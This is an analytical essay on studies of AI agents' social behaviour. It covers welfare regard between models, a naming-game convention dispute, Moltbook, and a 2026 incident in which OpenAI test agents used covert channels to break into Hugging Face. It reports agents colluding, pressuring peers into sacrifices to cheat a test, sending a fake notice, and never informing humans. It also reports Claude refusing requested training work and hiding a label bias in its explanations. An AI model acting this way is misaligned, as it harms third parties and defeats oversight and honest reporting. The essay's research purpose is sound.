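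How much care the models showed depended on the situation. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 together comforted the subagent 43% of the time as managers, but supported the struggling agent only 14% of the time as peers. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a manager may feel responsible for a subagent in a way that a peer does not. However, the agents' problems also differed, since one had received abuse and the other was stuck on its work.

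A separate test on Claude isolated the effect of role more cleanly. In a coworker environment where agents shared capacity for testing code, the experimenters changed only the description of Claude's job. Claude gave at close to the highest possible rate when its instructions made it responsible for allocating capacity among all the agents, and gave almost nothing when they made it responsible only for its own service. A small change to an agent's standing instructions could therefore affect its behavior more than anything its partner did.

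#### Protection built into experiments

In the researcher setting, the request did not suggest that the experiment might harm the model under study. When the experiment gave that model a task it could not complete, Claude added a way for the model to leave in 29% of its designs, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for Gemini. Claude also wrote a closing message 15% of the time, explaining what had happened and thanking the model, as researchers do with human volunteers.

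How often models added protections depended heavily on the purpose of the research. They did so in only 3% of experiments that measured reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task), compared with 33% of experiments on emotional instability and 43% of those where the user was just curious to watch agents spiral. The rate also rose when the user described the work as research on AI welfare.

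Concern for another model can conflict with instructions. Claude refused 98% of requests to train a model in a way that would undermine that model's reports about its own welfare, while Kimi, the next most protective model, refused 28%. Cassel and colleagues found no covert sabotage of experiments, but they warn that an agent concerned for another's welfare may have a reason to shield it from human monitoring, correction or shutdown.

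### Whom the models help, and when

Claude showed regard in 48% of cases when the recipient was another Claude model and in 36% when the recipient was from a different family. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse than agents from other families.

To find out what caused Claude's preference, the experimenters misidentified the model it was dealing with in a coworker environment about procurement. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when it was labeled Opus 4.8, but gave them to Opus 4.8 only 15% of the time when it was labeled GPT-5.5. Only the label had a clear effect on Claude's choices, not the actual model.

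The two models behaved differently as partners. GPT-5.5, for instance, made fewer requests for resources. Yet in this environment Claude's generosity depended much more on the name than on what its partner did, which matters for the dispute over interaction and design. Chen's arbitrary group labels had a similar effect on agents with no shared history. Interaction might matter more if the agents dealt with each other long enough to build trust or a reputation, which these encounters did not allow.

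Claude seldom mentioned the label when explaining its decisions. In the procurement environment, when the other agent had a Claude label, Claude justified giving it resources as "maximizing efficiency" in 76% of sessions. When the agent had another label, Claude justified keeping the resources by citing the need to focus on its own task in 87%. Across all settings, when the recipient was a Claude model, Claude admitted that this had influenced its decision in about 10% of transcripts, denied it in 3%, and did not mention the recipient's identity in 71%. The experimenters could read only summaries of Claude's private reasoning, so they may have missed some admissions. Even so, a forum that relied on Claude's own account of its allocations would usually fail to discover the bias. It would need to compare many decisions that differed only in the label.

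#### Size

In another test, the experimenters asked Claude to design experiments on 66 models of different sizes. Claude expressed more concern about larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that concern and size followed exactly the same order. Its only information about a model's size came from the name, such as Qwen3-32B. A model's score on a standard knowledge test did not help predict Claude's concern once size was accounted for. When designing an experiment on Gemma-7B, a small model, Claude reasoned that the chance of morally significant suffering was low.

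This looks more like a judgement about which systems could have welfare than an emotional response, because Claude had not yet interacted with the model and was only planning what to do with it. The judgement may be reasonable, but nobody knows whether larger models are more likely to suffer.

#### Distress

The experimenters had Claude choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a peer, whose message expressed one of five levels of distress. Claude continued its own task at the three lowest levels, which ranged from no distress to moderate distress, but almost always helped at the two highest.

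An agent that cared about its peer would respond this way, but so would one that had learned to treat expressions of distress as a reason to help, without any concern for that peer. The test changed only the wording, so it does not show whether Claude can tell real difficulty from a convincing performance of it.

Other agents could exploit such a tendency. In the computing queue, agents whose requests were refused occasionally tried to cheat or deceive the agent that had refused them. One Gemini agent sent a Kimi agent a fake official notice saying that the simulation was over and that the Kimi agent should cancel its jobs. The targeted agents usually recognised such tricks, but an exaggerated account of distress would be harder to expose than a fake notice.

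#### Cost

Claude also considered how intervening would affect other conversations. As a monitor, it learned that intervening in a hostile conversation would leave some number of others unreviewed. It always intervened when that number was below three, and intervened less often as the number rose towards 200. These figures come from only three of the six hostile conversations, because the number left unreviewed made no difference in the other three.

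The burden in this test fell mainly on agents in the unreviewed conversations, who might also have needed help, so Claude was deciding how to divide its attention among possible recipients. The computing queue is a better test of self-sacrifice, because an agent that gave up places risked missing its own deadline. Claude was among the less generous models in that test.

### Behaviour and motive

Cassel and colleagues call what they measured "apparent" welfare regard because their definition requires an agent to consider another for the other's sake, and behaviour in the experiments cannot establish that motive. A model might comfort another because training has made it helpful to everyone, because it is following human norms, or because it avoids anything that resembles distress. It might share resources because it assumes that all the agents are working towards the same goal. Even when a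 model writes that it is worried about another's welfare, that worry may not have caused its behaviour.

They also had to assume that what is good for people, such as kindness or a chance to leave, is good for models. Some models may have suspected they were being tested, although such suspicion appeared in fewer than 1% of transcripts.

The same uncertainty affects other research on how models treat one another. In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models may act to protect other models. Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* said the result might reflect how the researchers set up the tests. Cassel and colleagues also do not claim that welfare regard explains why some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own tasks for others during the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

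The general aversion to distress would be among the easiest of the rival explanations to test. An experimenter could give a model two ways to respond to a struggling agent: solving its problem or blocking its messages. An aversion to distress alone would give the model no reason to prefer the first. If the model reliably chose to solve the problem, even when that took much more work, concern for the other agent would become more plausible, though a habit of being helpful could still produce the same choice.

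## Whether group behaviour is recalled from human writing

Language models learn from text in which people comfort each other, blame each other and apologise. When one model apologises and another forgives it, they may be continuing a kind of scene that appeared often in their training data. A group of models that forms a norm or punishes a cheat may be doing the same, because novels, social science and online forums all describe groups of people doing these things.

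If agents recall their group behaviour from human writing, both accounts have a problem. The agents' interaction would only trigger a script they had already learned, and a single model writing both parts might produce much the same scene. The design account does slightly better, since the script is stored in the individual agent's weights. But no developer chose the script. The model learned it from a vast amount of text, and it originally came from interaction between people. The behaviour would be "designed" only in the broad sense that includes everything a model learns in training.

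Recalled behaviour can still be genuine, as people also learn from others how to apologise. But an agent that only follows a script may keep following it when it no longer fits the situation. Simulations of such agents would also reveal little about how norms form, because they might only repeat what researchers have already written.

Ferrarotti and colleagues accept part of this point. A language model's weights stay fixed while it interacts, so they regard its individual behaviour as an expression of what it learned from language. But they think something new can still appear in the group, which they call "second-order emergence". A dispute that began in 2025 concerns one of the simplest possible cases, a group of agents settling on a name.

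### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested four models in a task called the naming game. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each agent chose a name from the same list, usually of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

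Each agent's prompt included a record of its last five interactions. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a wider group, so agents had a reason to agree with their current partner but none to seek agreement across the population.

Most populations had 24 agents. Early pairs rarely matched, and several names were about equally popular for a while. Then one name spread until every agent used it. Three of the models reached this point within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a name about as quickly.

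#### A group bias without a bias on the first move

Some names won more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A from the start, so the group settled on A. But groups also favoured certain names when their members began with no detectable preference. When agents running on Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, they chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from half, yet their populations settled on M more often than on Q.

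The agents came to favour M because of how they responded to their memories. After a match, an agent nearly always kept its name, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. On the second move, agents still chose the two names equally often. By the third, some had failed twice. Those that had played M and then Q returned to M in 85% of cases, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q in only 45%. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M rose to 56%. Agents then met M more often in successful rounds, which reinforced the preference.

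Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased even when its members, tested alone, are not. That is true of the first move, but the figures for the third move describe how one agent responds to a given history. An experimenter could therefore find the same imbalance by showing a single agent a written record. The tendency was already in the weights, and interaction supplied the histories that triggered it. A solo baseline would miss it if it tested only agents with empty memories.

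#### How a minority changed the convention

In another experiment, every agent began with the same single name in its memory, as if the group had long agreed on it. The researchers then added agents that always used the other name. With enough of these committed agents, the whole population switched to that name. Otherwise, it settled into a mixed state.

The number of committed agents needed to overturn a name varied widely. In a Llama 3 population of 48, one agent (2%) could overturn the weaker name. For Llama 2, the highest figure was 67%, which is a majority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues attribute the differences to at least two factors, the model and the name the group already used. The Llama 3 figure is not strictly comparable with the others because the Llama 3 populations were twice as large, their agents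 had a shorter memory, and the researchers used a different rule to find the critical size.

### The objection from leaked training data

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The first is to a rule in the simulation code that, after a match, removes every name from an agent's stock except the one that matched. They argue that this makes later matches on that name more likely, so the name's success is trivial.

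Their second, broader objection is that the models may have learned how naming games and similar coordination games go, and may simply reproduce the expected result. Researchers have studied these games for decades, and the papers are probably in the training data. Machine-learning researchers call it data leakage when a model's training data includes material related to the test.

To check, Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that the game would converge, though less reliably.

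This evidence is weaker than it looks. The first question prompted the models to look for a resemblance, and a model that recognises a game when asked may not use that knowledge when it plays. The best move after a success also follows from the rules in the prompt, so a model could work it out without having read about it.

### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game. They point out that the rule treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why a group favours one of them. According to their original paper, agents also saw the full list of names before every choice.

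To test for leakage, researchers asked several models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player. The researchers argue that a model with this belief would not be following a script for group agreement. They also argue that the strategy the models recommended, which was to keep the same letter for good once a pair had settled on it, would prevent group agreement. For example, if one pair settled on F and another on J, the group of four would stay divided.

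They add that a model following a script towards a fixed result should keep using an established name, yet their model populations switched to names promoted by committed minorities. The strength and direction of the group bias also differed between models, which is hard to explain if all of them were recalling the same literature.

These arguments work well against the idea that the models remembered an outcome, but less well against the idea that they remembered a rule. In the two-name game, agents kept a name that worked and dropped one that failed, a rule game theorists have long called "win-stay, lose-shift". A model could have learned this rule from its training text or worked it out from the payoffs, and the group would reach agreement either way. The rule would also make the group vulnerable to a stubborn minority.

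Barrie and Törnberg therefore show that agreement alone is poor evidence that language models invented their own way of forming conventions. In an abstract dated May 2025, they made the stronger claim that leakage explains the results "better". Their tests do not support this claim, because they never compare how well the two explanations predict the agents' moves. Barrie and Törnberg also say almost nothing about the group bias, which is the hardest result for them to explain because Llama 3.1 could not have learned from any published paper that M should beat Q.

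Flint Ashery and colleagues show that the convention the group adopted depended on the agents' encounters, but they do not show where the agents' responses to those encounters came from.

Their defence is also hard to extend to empathy and accountability. They chose the naming game partly because no name is the right answer, which leaves a model little to recall. They concede that leakage may spoil other experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if it is rejected. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models gave existing research as the basis for their choices. Tests of apology and care are open to the same problem, because human writing is full of examples of what a decent person would do.

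### Controls for recall

The easiest control is to replace familiar words. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the naming game with names made of six random characters, and separately with reworded prompts. Groups still reached a biased agreement. They also tested how a version of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning responded to different memories, using random names that it initially chose about equally often. A bias appeared by the second interaction, so the bias does not require fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that the developers put it there deliberately.

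But random names change only the vocabulary. The prompt still states that matching earns points, and Barrie and Törnberg doubt that such changes would stop a model from recognising the game. A study of apologies would have the same problem. An experimenter could replace "sorry" with a meaningless string, but once the prompt defined the string as an admission of fault, the model could again draw on how people write about apologies.

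Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that cannot be in any model's training data. They admit this is hard, because the game must also capture something worth knowing about human behaviour. An easier option is to keep a familiar situation but give it unfamiliar payoffs. For instance, each apology could take two points from the agent that receives it. A model repeating a script would probably go on apologising, while one acting to protect its partner's score should stop.

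Neither result would be conclusive. If a model kept apologising, it might have misread the rules, as some models may have in the apology experiments. If it stopped, that would show it can adjust to new rules, but its concern for the partner could still come from human writing.

Agents trained from scratch by reward, such as Köster's berry collectors, can't be recalling group behaviour from human writing because they weren't trained on any. Their behaviour shows that punishment and compliance can develop without human text. This doesn't show that language models acquire norms in the same way, and the experimenters' choice of rewards may guide reward-trained agents as strongly as text guides a language model.

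The most direct control would be to train a language model on text that excludes the relevant material. Barrie and Törnberg consider leakage intractable in these simulations without strict control over the training data. For the naming game, the material to remove is a fairly small body of research, but a filter that matches phrases would miss paraphrases.

Removing empathy and blame from the training text would be much harder, because they appear in most writing about people. A model trained without them might fail to help only because it could not recognise what others need. As in a lesion test, the experimenter would need a control, here a model trained with an equal amount of unrelated text removed.

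Barrie and Törnberg also mention that researchers could examine an existing model by looking for internal features that represent a known game, or by measuring the probability the model assigns to the prompt, which should be higher for familiar text. It is an open question whether either method would work for simulated societies.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a message board for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, had none of these controls. Within days, its agents were discussing their own consciousness, posting manifestos against humanity and promoting a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. These themes are also familiar from science fiction and human forums, and people could tell their agents what to post, though some observers took the posts as a sign that a machine society was emerging.

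#### How far owners steered the posts

Most agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at intervals to do a list of tasks. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some leave the agent much more freedom than others. These files can even instruct an agent to act independently. One file reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) states that the agent has "FULL autonomy" and should not wait for human input.

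In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to detect more direct steering from the timing of posts. An agent running on its own should post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by a person will post at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, which gives 0 for a perfectly regular agent. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

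The method probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *q* each time, its score will be about √(1 − *q*), which is below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts half the time scores about 0.71 and falls into the unclear group, although nobody is prompting it. A long outage can also make a regular agent look irregular. An agent with 19 gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours would score above 1.5.

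Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents posting had irregular timing. Li takes this to mean that human-operated agents came back first. But elsewhere Li says that regular posters increased later because they needed no manual reconfiguration. The two explanations conflict, which weakens the shutdown as confirmation of the method.

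*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a very different estimate, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures. It suggests that people steered only about 15% to 20% of active posters and that most of the others were fully autonomous. That study first removed a large amount of automated spam, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study had data on what owners typed. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) also warns that one person may control several agents and that some posts may come from people pretending to be agents.

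Li also traced six popular themes to their earliest posts. None began with an agent that was clearly autonomous by Li's measure. Three, including Crustafarianism and talk of consciousness, came from agents with irregular timing. The manifestos came from an agent in the unclear group, but they became about seven times rarer after the shutdown. Li takes this as evidence that people had been driving them, though the novelty may also have worn off. A fifth theme, agents writing about "my human", echoed wording in the platform's instructions. The sixth, secret languages, had no clear origin.

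This is a good reason not to treat the famous posts as evidence of spontaneous machine culture, although irregular timing does not prove that a person wrote a particular post. Li also argues that the absurd humour of Crustafarianism suggests a human author, but a language model can easily write in that style.

#### Whether agents adapted to one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents changed in response to votes. They split each agent's posts into successive batches (of ten, for example) and compared the most and least popular posts in each batch with the posts that followed. If an agent learned from votes, its later posts should become more like its popular ones. On average, this did not happen, and the results were almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

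In a second test, Li, Li and Zhou checked whether agents that commented on a post then wrote posts more like it, as they should if agents influence each other. They compared up to about 20 of the agent's posts before and after each comment and found no movement towards the commented post on average. The results largely overlapped with those for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. More active agents were also more consistent over time, which fits the view that their content came from the model or its initial prompt.

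These tests measure the topics and wording of posts, so they might not detect an agent becoming kinder or more honest while writing about the same subjects. Some agents may also have lacked the memory needed to adapt. Li, Li and Zhou describe Moltbook agents as having memory, whereas *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes them as keeping none between sessions. Owners could set this differently for each agent. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions may respond to other agents while it is running, but it cannot learn from earlier votes.

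Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. They found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and that only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Only 1,084 comments received a downvote. These figures matter for accountability because authors can't answer complaints in threads they never return to, and the group hardly uses downvotes to sanction its members.

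The platform's instructions had a much clearer effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to the files that agents downloaded and followed. Fixed limits, such as a cap on how often agents could post, changed behaviour immediately. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in their task list. Other things on the platform also changed during this period, so a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that each instruction caused the change that followed it.

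The agents in the naming game did respond to their partners, but every prompt contained a record of recent encounters, and the agents' points depended on using it. Agents on Moltbook had no comparable incentive to take account of others, and many may have had no usable record. A fairer test of whether Moltbook agents can adapt would give some of them a reliable memory of past replies and a task that depends on those replies, and leave the rest unchanged.

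## Why some agents gave up their own tasks in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a separate task and meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. Some then risked or gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the rest. The agents had real partners and a history of their own, unlike in most of the experiments on apology and care, but there was no control group.

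*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. They warn that its output contained errors and often reflected the viewpoint of the agents it was describing.

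### What happened on the message board

Each task asked an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness, and some tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with hopeless tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered the board while doing so.

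About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many agents believed they could no longer pass. They had seen the correct answer to their task through a shortcut, and they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them for it. They called themselves "poisoned". But OpenAI ran no such check, and Wijk and colleagues understand that an agent could have passed by submitting the answer. An agent that gave up its run because it thought it had nothing to lose may therefore have forfeited a pass.

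The group wanted information that it could get only through risky experiments, and an agent whose experiment went wrong would probably fail its own task. Some agents seem to have volunteered without any pressure. One that used the name 49903 suggested a way to send information back to the board after submitting an answer, and several agents near the end of their computing budgets tried it. The senders would have stopped running by the time the information arrived, so they could not use it themselves. One agent reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that this would be altruistic. Agent 49903 backed out because it decided that the risk to its own task outweighed what the others would learn.

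Later, a coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, adding "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against going ahead but that fairness was in favour. A different agent, which still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it on.

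Wijk and colleagues could not find out how that last experiment went, or confirm that KAM1196A carried out its own. They did see a number of other cases in which agents crashed or ended their own runs while giving the board useful information. One agent was asked in a message whether it accepted "permadeath", but it stood to lose only its remaining budget and its chance of passing. The model's weights were unaffected, and other copies kept running.

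### Five explanations

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, who studies cooperation and solidarity at Tel Aviv University. The agents' training may have rewarded group success, they may have given in to repeated requests, or they may have copied patterns of solidarity from human writing. Online discussion of the incident has added two more: that the sacrifices served each agent's own goal, and that the agents identified with the group.

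An invented example separates the first of these from self-interest. Suppose 100 agents each have a 5% chance of passing. If one agent gives up its own chance of passing in order to run an experiment, and this raises the chance for each of the other 99 to 20%, the expected number of passes rises from 5 to 19.8. Multi-agent reinforcement learning that rewarded every agent for the group's total would teach agents to give up their own chances in this way. They might still do so in a test that scored each agent separately.

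OpenAI gives this explanation some indirect support. It trains its most advanced models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that their habit of improvising other channels grew out of that training. Agents sometimes used such channels during training, and the training reinforced the behaviour. However, OpenAI offers this to explain why the agents communicated, and giving up a task goes further than communicating. OpenAI also removed some details of the research model's training from the independent report, so outsiders cannot easily check whether its agents had ever shared a reward.

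Rubin's second hypothesis is that models trained to be helpful and agreeable may comply if other agents keep asking. This fits KAM1196A and the agent with the large budget, which both hesitated until others pressed them, but it fits the early volunteers less well. Agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers.

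The agents wrote about fairness, commitments and "the collective", which supports the third hypothesis. But human writing is also full of loyal employees and whistleblowers, so a general tendency to imitate it does not explain why the agents were loyal to each other and not to the people running the test.

#### Whether sacrifice could be selfish

Self-interest partly explains the sacrifices. Suppose the agents in the example agree to choose the experimenter by lot. Before the draw, each has a 99% chance of not being chosen and then a 20% chance of passing, or 19.8% overall. That is much better than 5%, so a selfish agent should join the scheme. Once an agent has been chosen, though, it has a 5% chance of passing if it backs out and no chance if it goes ahead, so it has no selfish reason to keep its promise unless something forces it to.

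The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left rather than choosing at random. These agents had the least time to benefit from anyone else's experiment, and many also thought that their score was already lost. An agent that thought so had no selfish reason to refuse or agree, so even slight concern for the others would be enough to make it agree. An agent that still had its 5% chance of passing would not need much more concern. Going ahead would give up that chance but raise the chances of each of 99 others by 15 percentage points, adding 14.85 expected passes in total, so the agent would have to value another agent's pass at only about 0.3% of its own.

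#### Whether the agents identified with the group

The remaining explanation is that the agents drew no firm line between their own goals and the group's. A model may treat any friendly text it reads, including requests from other agents, as part of the work it is already doing. The constant use of "we" in the agents' reasoning is weak evidence for this, because the agent with the large budget used "we" for itself, as distinct from the team. It wrote that "we" had budget left, and that a sacrifice would help the "team" but forfeit "our chance".

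### Tests that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could apply the ordered comparisons described earlier to an agent of this kind. With no other agents running, they would first give a fresh copy a written note saying that ending its run would help other agents. They could then place it among agents it had never worked with, and repeat both tests on a version with different training.

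| Explanation | Alone with a note | Among strangers | After different training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward for group success** | Gives up its run if enough others would gain | Helps those that seem to be on its team | Stops if training rewarded only its own score |
| **Agreement under pressure** | Ignores one mild request but gives in to repeated ones | Gives in whoever is asking | Stops if training taught it to resist pressure |
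| **Solidarity in human text** | Helps if the note reads like a story about comrades | Helps if the wording makes them comrades | Continues in other models trained on similar text |
| **The agent's own goal** | Gives up only a run it thinks it has lost | Treats them like anyone else unless they can repay it | Continues in any model that pursues its own score |
| **Identification with the group** | Has little reason to help a group it has not joined | Helps more once they have worked together | Weakens if training separates its task from others' messages |

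Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report running any of these tests on self-sacrifice, and the independent investigation did not cover how training produced the agents' behaviour. The closest experiments used a test OpenAI built after the incident to measure how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. The break-in rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. This shows that standing instructions can greatly affect an agent's behaviour, at least for break-ins.

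MINT Lab's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward, without the alignment training that Anthropic normally includes. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the model escaped from its restricted environment in 11% of runs. This bears on why agents break out, but it doesn't explain why some gave up their own tasks, because an agent can break out entirely for its own benefit.

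No experiment on strangers resembles the incident as closely. The welfare regard study found that Claude was more generous to partners labelled as Claude models, so a test on OpenAI's agents should vary both the partner's label and its actual model.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. An agent could have more than one motive, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The result suggests that most agents joined at least partly for their own tasks. It is weaker evidence about why some agents gave up their own runs, because joining the attack did not usually require that.

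Other behaviour is harder to explain by self-interest. Agents freely shared discoveries that did not help their own tasks, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. The investigators did not notice agents free-riding on others' useful work.

The recorded sacrifices probably had several causes. Pressure mattered in some cases, many agents thought they had little to lose, and at least a few wrote about helping others before any recruiter approached them. An experiment could separate these influences by varying whether an agent thinks it can still pass and whether anyone pressures it. If agents gave up a real chance of passing without any pressure, neither self-interest nor agreeableness would be enough to explain it. The experiment could also vary the number of agents who would benefit, which should matter most after training on group reward, and the wording of the request, which should matter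 most if the agents are following a human script.

Whichever explanation is right, the board was necessary, because an isolated agent had nobody to help and no recruiter to answer. But the agents' own dispositions also mattered, since many began to share information and accept assignments almost as soon as they found the board.

### How the agents answered to one another

Some agents on the board soon began managing others. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Agents reported their results and sometimes asked others to audit them. They also developed shared rules, under which "HOLD" meant that others should wait, "VETO" blocked a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a shared resource.

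These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another member had a backup but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could make changes. It checked how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown for objections, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the member. Elsewhere, an agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied.

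Agents also admitted mistakes. Several had set off false alarms while testing ways to send information, and had to apologise to the board and explain what had happened. Another reported accidentally posting under a different agent's name. Because anyone could use any name, some agents began signing important messages with a cryptographic key. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages by 13 July, although one agent accepted a signature without checking it. The signatures gave these agents a lasting identity that others could check, which is part of what accountability requires.

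This comes closer to accountability between machines than the sanctions in most simulations do. Agents gave accounts of their conduct, others could question them, and a veto was a judgement that could stop a plan. Consequences were the weakest part. Wijk and colleagues describe no regular penalty for ignoring a hold, and one agent complained that many others were ignoring holds.

### Why answering to peers was not enough

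The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious, but more often agents noted a concern and carried on. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack, and none did. One thought reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that it had no user to notify. None looked for another way to reach a person. Some treated the board as the proper authority instead, including one that found a private key in logs and asked the other agents for urgent containment.

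The investigation found no group decision against informing a human. Hardly any agent raised the question, and there was no vote. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, claims instead that the agents "unanimously decided against informing a human at any point". The difference matters for accountability, because a group that debates whether to inform people and decides against it has at least recognised that it might answer to them. Most of these agents never seem to have recognised that.

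In one case, accountability to peers protected an outsider. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security, and the first agent obeyed. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed the idea probably took part in the attack.

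Peer pressure worked in the opposite direction with KAM1196A. The other agent held it to a promise to help the group cheat on a test. Peers can enforce only their own standards, and the people responsible for the test had no say in those. Similarly, a bookkeeper for a price-fixing cartel may account to its members for every payment while telling the regulator nothing.

OpenAI's staff did not learn about the attack from the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says a security alert on 19 July led it to investigate its own agents, and that the next day it found evidence connecting them to the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know about the outside attack until Hugging Face disclosed it.

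Investigators then pieced together what the agents had done from their messages and transcripts. These records provided the information that accountability starts with, but the independent investigators had no chance to question the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated. By 23 July, the company had shut down all work using that family of models and locked away the weights. Most of the agents had stopped running by then, so they could not defend themselves or change their behaviour in response.

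OpenAI itself can still answer for what happened. It published its own report and let Wijk and colleagues investigate, although it chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from what they published. They could question OpenAI's researchers and publish their findings, but someone else would have to impose any penalty.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would let people intervene sooner, but it would not show whether an agent would report a problem on its own. To test that, an experimenter could give some agents a direct way to contact a person and tell them that reporting problems was part of their job. If those agents contacted the person, the silence in July may have been due partly to the agents' instructions and the lack of an obvious contact. If they still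 took their concerns only to other agents, their training would be the more likely cause.
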